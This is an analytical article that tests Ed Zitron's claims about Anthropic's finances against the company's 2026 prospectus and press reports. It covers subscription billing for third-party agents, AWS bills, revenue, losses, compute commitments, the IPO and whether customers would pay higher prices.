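On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with third-party agents such as OpenClaw. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* attributes the ban to prompt caching. Anthropic designs Claude Code to reuse as much cached text as possible, and outside tools may do this less well.

In May Anthropic announced that it would allow these tools again but bill them separately from 15 June. Subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, to spend at API prices. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude Code, called this a major cost increase for heavy users. It estimated that subscriptions had given them 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money would buy through the API. At that rate, Anthropic would break even on such a subscriber only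 if serving costs were about 3% to 7% of API prices, below even Alderson's estimate.

Anthropic paused the separate billing on 15 June, so it never took effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that third-party tools would still draw on a plan's ordinary limits. However, Anthropic says in its terms that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" and that it designed the subscription login for its own applications.

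In October Anthropic added API credits to the more expensive individual plans without taking anything away. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists monthly credits of $100 for the $100 plan and $200 for the $200 plan. Subscribers can spend the credits on building their own tools but not on ordinary Claude Code sessions. A subscriber who spends them all gets the whole fee back in API use. If serving costs were close to API prices, Anthropic would lose money on any of these subscribers who also used Claude Code. It may be counting on low serving costs, or on many people never claiming the credits, which expire each month.

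The three prices Zitron described have not changed. At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the $100 plan Max and the $200 plan Ultra, and removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the weekly allowances stayed the same. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Ultra's weekly allowance as ten times Pro's, so the plan already had that same multiple when it was sold as "Max 20x". Pro subscribers must now pay extra for Fable, a more advanced model, while Max subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on it.

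Large companies have faced a much bigger change. Anthropic used to charge them $40 or $200 per user each month, including a set amount of use. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, agents used too much for those fees to be sustainable. The new plan charges $20 a month for each Claude Code user and bills all tokens separately. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, describes this as a move from "extreme discounts" to API prices. An employer now pays $1,020 a month for Claude Code if a programmer uses $1,000 of tokens, where a $200 seat might once have been enough.

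## Anthropic's cloud bills, revenue and prospectus

In October 2025 Zitron published monthly figures for what he said Anthropic had paid AWS since January 2024. They totaled $1.36 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. He estimated Anthropic's revenue for those nine months at $2.55 billion, so AWS alone appeared to cost more than the company earned. He concluded that Anthropic's costs rose in line with its revenue and that the company could become profitable only by charging prices its customers would refuse to pay. Much of this can be checked against the accounts Anthropic published a year later.

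### Where the numbers came from

Zitron did not name his sources or publish any documents. He wrote that he was "100% confident" in the figures, that other sources had confirmed them, and that they were final cash payments after discounts and credits.

The bills cover everything Anthropic bought from AWS, so they mix training, inference, storage and databases. They leave out salaries, Google Cloud, and the share of sales that Amazon keeps when it sells Claude to its own customers.

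Zitron worked out monthly revenue from press reports of annualized revenue. He had no report for April, so he assumed steady growth. Where reports were vague, he usually rounded up, treating "approaching $7 billion" as $7 billion.

| Month in 2025 | AWS bill | Estimated revenue | Bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $188.5 million | $83 million | 227% |
| February | $181.2 million | $116 million | 156% |
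| March | $240.3 million | $166 million | 145% |
| April | $221.6 million | $204 million | 109% |
| May | $286.7 million | $250 million | 115% |
| June | $321.4 million | $333 million | 97% |
| July | $323.2 million | $416 million | 78% |
| August | $383.7 million | $416 million | 92% |
| September | $518.9 million | $583 million | 89% |

Zitron's revenue estimates were very accurate. They total about $1.15 billion for the first half of 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the filed figure as $1.2 billion. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on a year earlier. That implies about $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025, the same as Zitron's total.

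Anthropic's accounts also make the AWS bills more believable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Together with the growth rates he gives for the second quarter, this implies that Anthropic spent about $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Zitron's AWS figures for Anthropic in those months total $1.44 billion, leaving about $890 million for Google Cloud and other suppliers.

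Zitron had guessed at that missing part. He calculated that Anthropic's computing costs for the nine months would be $3.3 billion if it spent 25% as much elsewhere as it did at AWS, $4.0 billion if it spent 50% as much, and $5.3 billion if it spent the same amount. The actual figure for the first half was about 62%, between his middle and high guesses. MarketWatch's figures for the third quarter imply that the nine-month total was at least $4 billion. So Zitron was right that Anthropic was spending far more on computing than it earned.

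### Did costs rise in line with revenue?

By Zitron's figures, Anthropic's monthly AWS bill rose by about $330 million between January and September 2025, and its monthly revenue rose by about $500 million. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 66 cents of extra AWS spending. Revenue grew much faster than the AWS bill, although Zitron described Anthropic's costs as "consistently and aggressively outpacing revenue".

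However, the other 34 cents had to pay for Google Cloud and everything else. The filed figures imply that total computing costs rose by about $1.08 for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2025. As Zitron argued, growth was not bringing Anthropic closer to covering its costs at that point.

The computing costs include training, so they don't show whether Anthropic lost money on each request. The AWS bills would look the same if inference were profitable and training were expanding quickly, or if inference lost money.

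The relationship between costs and revenue then changed. The table combines Parekh's ratios and growth rates with quarterly revenue from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and the half-year computing cost from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Some quarterly costs are approximate because they are calculated from these figures.

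| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.76 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.40 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.55 billion | $0.48 |

If the AWS bill had kept rising in a straight line from Zitron's January and September figures, it alone would have been about $8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's computing costs from all suppliers were only about $5.5 billion that quarter. His claim was fairly accurate for early 2025 but wrong as a forecast.

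The third quarter of 2026 was better for Zitron's argument. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion to $17.0 billion, but its profit, by the company's own adjusted measure, rose only from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. More than 90 cents of each extra dollar went to costs. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but the previous year's improvement had at least paused.

### How much prices would have had to rise

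Zitron's 2024 guess of a ten- to hundredfold price rise was less absurd for Anthropic than for OpenAI, if prices had to cover all spending immediately. Anthropic reportedly burned $5.6 billion in cash in 2024, and its filed revenue was only $386 million, so customers would have had to pay about fifteen times as much to cover everything. But more than half of the cash went on a one-off payment for access to data centres, and without it the multiple was about eight or less. Much of the rest paid for training and other investment in future products. The direct cost of serving customers was only about twice revenue that year.

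Zitron's 2025 estimate that doubling prices might be enough was much closer, though slightly low. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion. It would have had to charge about 2.8 times as much to cover its operating costs, including training and salaries, even if every customer had stayed.

Anthropic closed most of this gap by selling far more, while its list prices generally fell. Zitron assumed in his calculations that only higher prices could raise revenue enough. He did not allow for Anthropic's revenue growing roughly fourteenfold in a year while its computing costs grew about fourfold.

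### Profit, loss and cash

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus it filed on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added results for the third quarter. These filings contain several measures of profit and loss, which give very different impressions of the company:

- **Operating cash flow** is the cash that the business brings in or uses up. Anthropic used $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.
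- **Operating profit or loss** is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including training and employees' shares. Anthropic lost $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026.
- **Net profit or loss** also includes interest and changes in the value of financial agreements. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

Of that $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares, which Anthropic had sold to raise funds. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though it did not involve spending money.

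Anthropic had told investors that it expected to use $3 billion in cash in 2025, but Zitron suspected that the company was much more expensive to run than people knew. Its operations used $1.5 billion in the first half, which was consistent with the forecast, although that figure leaves out some long-term investment. Its reported losses were much larger. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, including an accounting charge of $34 billion.

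The remaining $8 billion may not be an operating loss. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), citing a leaked draft, reports a 2025 loss of more than $8 billion "on an operating basis". Parekh gives $7.7 billion after removing only the charge for the notes. In the first half of 2026, the same subtraction leaves a loss of $8.4 billion, twelve times the actual operating loss, because other financial agreements also changed in value. The 2025 figure could include similar changes. It supports Zitron's suspicion that losses were large, but it can't be compared directly with a forecast of cash spending.

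Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of revenue, and its adjusted margin was 19%. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz had given the third-quarter margin as 11%, from a Bloomberg report published before the amendment.

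"Adjusted" means excluding shares given to employees and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion of these charitable charges for matching its employees' donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding employees' shares is harder to justify, because Anthropic would probably have to pay its staff more cash if it stopped giving them shares. But both measures include the cost of training, so Zitron's complaint that AI companies call inference profitable by ignoring that cost doesn't apply to these figures.

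Cash flow can also make the business look stronger than it is. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, more than its operating loss. Most of the money earning that interest had come from investors, and the interest will shrink as Anthropic spends that money.

### Zitron's replies in 2026

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, of $559 million, in the second quarter. Zitron (2026) replied in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that the profit came from a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, with reduced fees in May and June. He argued that if Anthropic had paid the full rate, its economics would have returned to "what they've always been".

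The discount could have been large enough to account for the entire profit. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $2.5 billion for the two months, so an average discount of more than 39% would have saved it more than the $974 million it eventually reported as profit. Zitron didn't know the size of the discount, but he was right to ask about it.

But the discount can't explain the longer-term improvement. Even if SpaceX had charged nothing in May and June, adding the full $2.5 billion to Anthropic's costs would raise its computing bill to about 70 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.76 a year earlier.

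Zitron also guessed, without giving evidence, that Anthropic might be counting customers' advance payments as revenue too early, or cutting costs by training less. But he also warned that the profit might not last beyond the second quarter, and Anthropic did have an operating loss in the third.

Zitron's other main objection was to a sworn statement that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, made in a court filing on 9 March 2026. Describing the harm Anthropic would suffer from the US government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, Rao put the company's revenue at "exceeding $5 billion to date". Zitron thought this contradicted reports of $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the reports were right, he argued, Rao had understated the company's revenue to a judge by billions of dollars.

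According to the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, or just over $5 billion in total. Rao probably used this total, which runs to the end of the last full year. The true total by 9 March was probably above $7 billion, so Rao's statement was accurate but out of date.

Zitron suggested that, if Rao was right, Anthropic's leaked annualized figures might have been "completely imaginary". Yet his estimates of 2025 revenue, which he based on such figures, closely matched the accounts. His estimates were less accurate when Anthropic was growing faster. For the first quarter of 2026, he calculated revenue of $5.25 billion from annualized figures, about 11% above the $4.73 billion in the filings.

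### The bills still to come

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments.

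The payments due in the first year are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, they average about $116 billion a year. If computing continued to cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $242 billion in annual revenue to support those payments, more than three times its third-quarter rate.

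That is possible for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter, but growth had been 144% in the quarter before. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it does not expect comparable growth to continue and cannot promise any growth. Revenue could therefore stop growing while the payments continue, which is more worrying than Zitron's argument that costs follow revenue.

Anthropic also has a reason to make long commitments. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of computing power under short-term agreements, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity. The commitments will lower its costs if demand grows as expected, but if demand falls, Anthropic will be paying for computers it doesn't need.

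Anthropic has plenty of money for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it has since sold shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and trading began on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

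In May Zitron had asked why Anthropic did not sell shares if it was so profitable. The successful sale makes it less likely that a cash shortage will soon force Anthropic to raise prices, but it doesn't prove that the business will pay for its commitments.

### Would customers pay more?

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means that existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

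This mostly reflects greater use, so it is weak evidence of how customers would react to higher prices for the same work. The nearest test is Anthropic's move to per-token billing for large companies, after which its total revenue kept growing. But Anthropic has not tried a general price increase, and customers who wanted more Claude may have accepted the billing change for reasons that would not apply to one.

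Competition was pushing prices down. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, cheaper new models and contractual discounts made Anthropic's revenue about $600 million lower than it would otherwise have been. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from customers who paid by usage, which exposes it directly to falling token prices. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so revenue could fall considerably if a few large buyers left or negotiated discounts.
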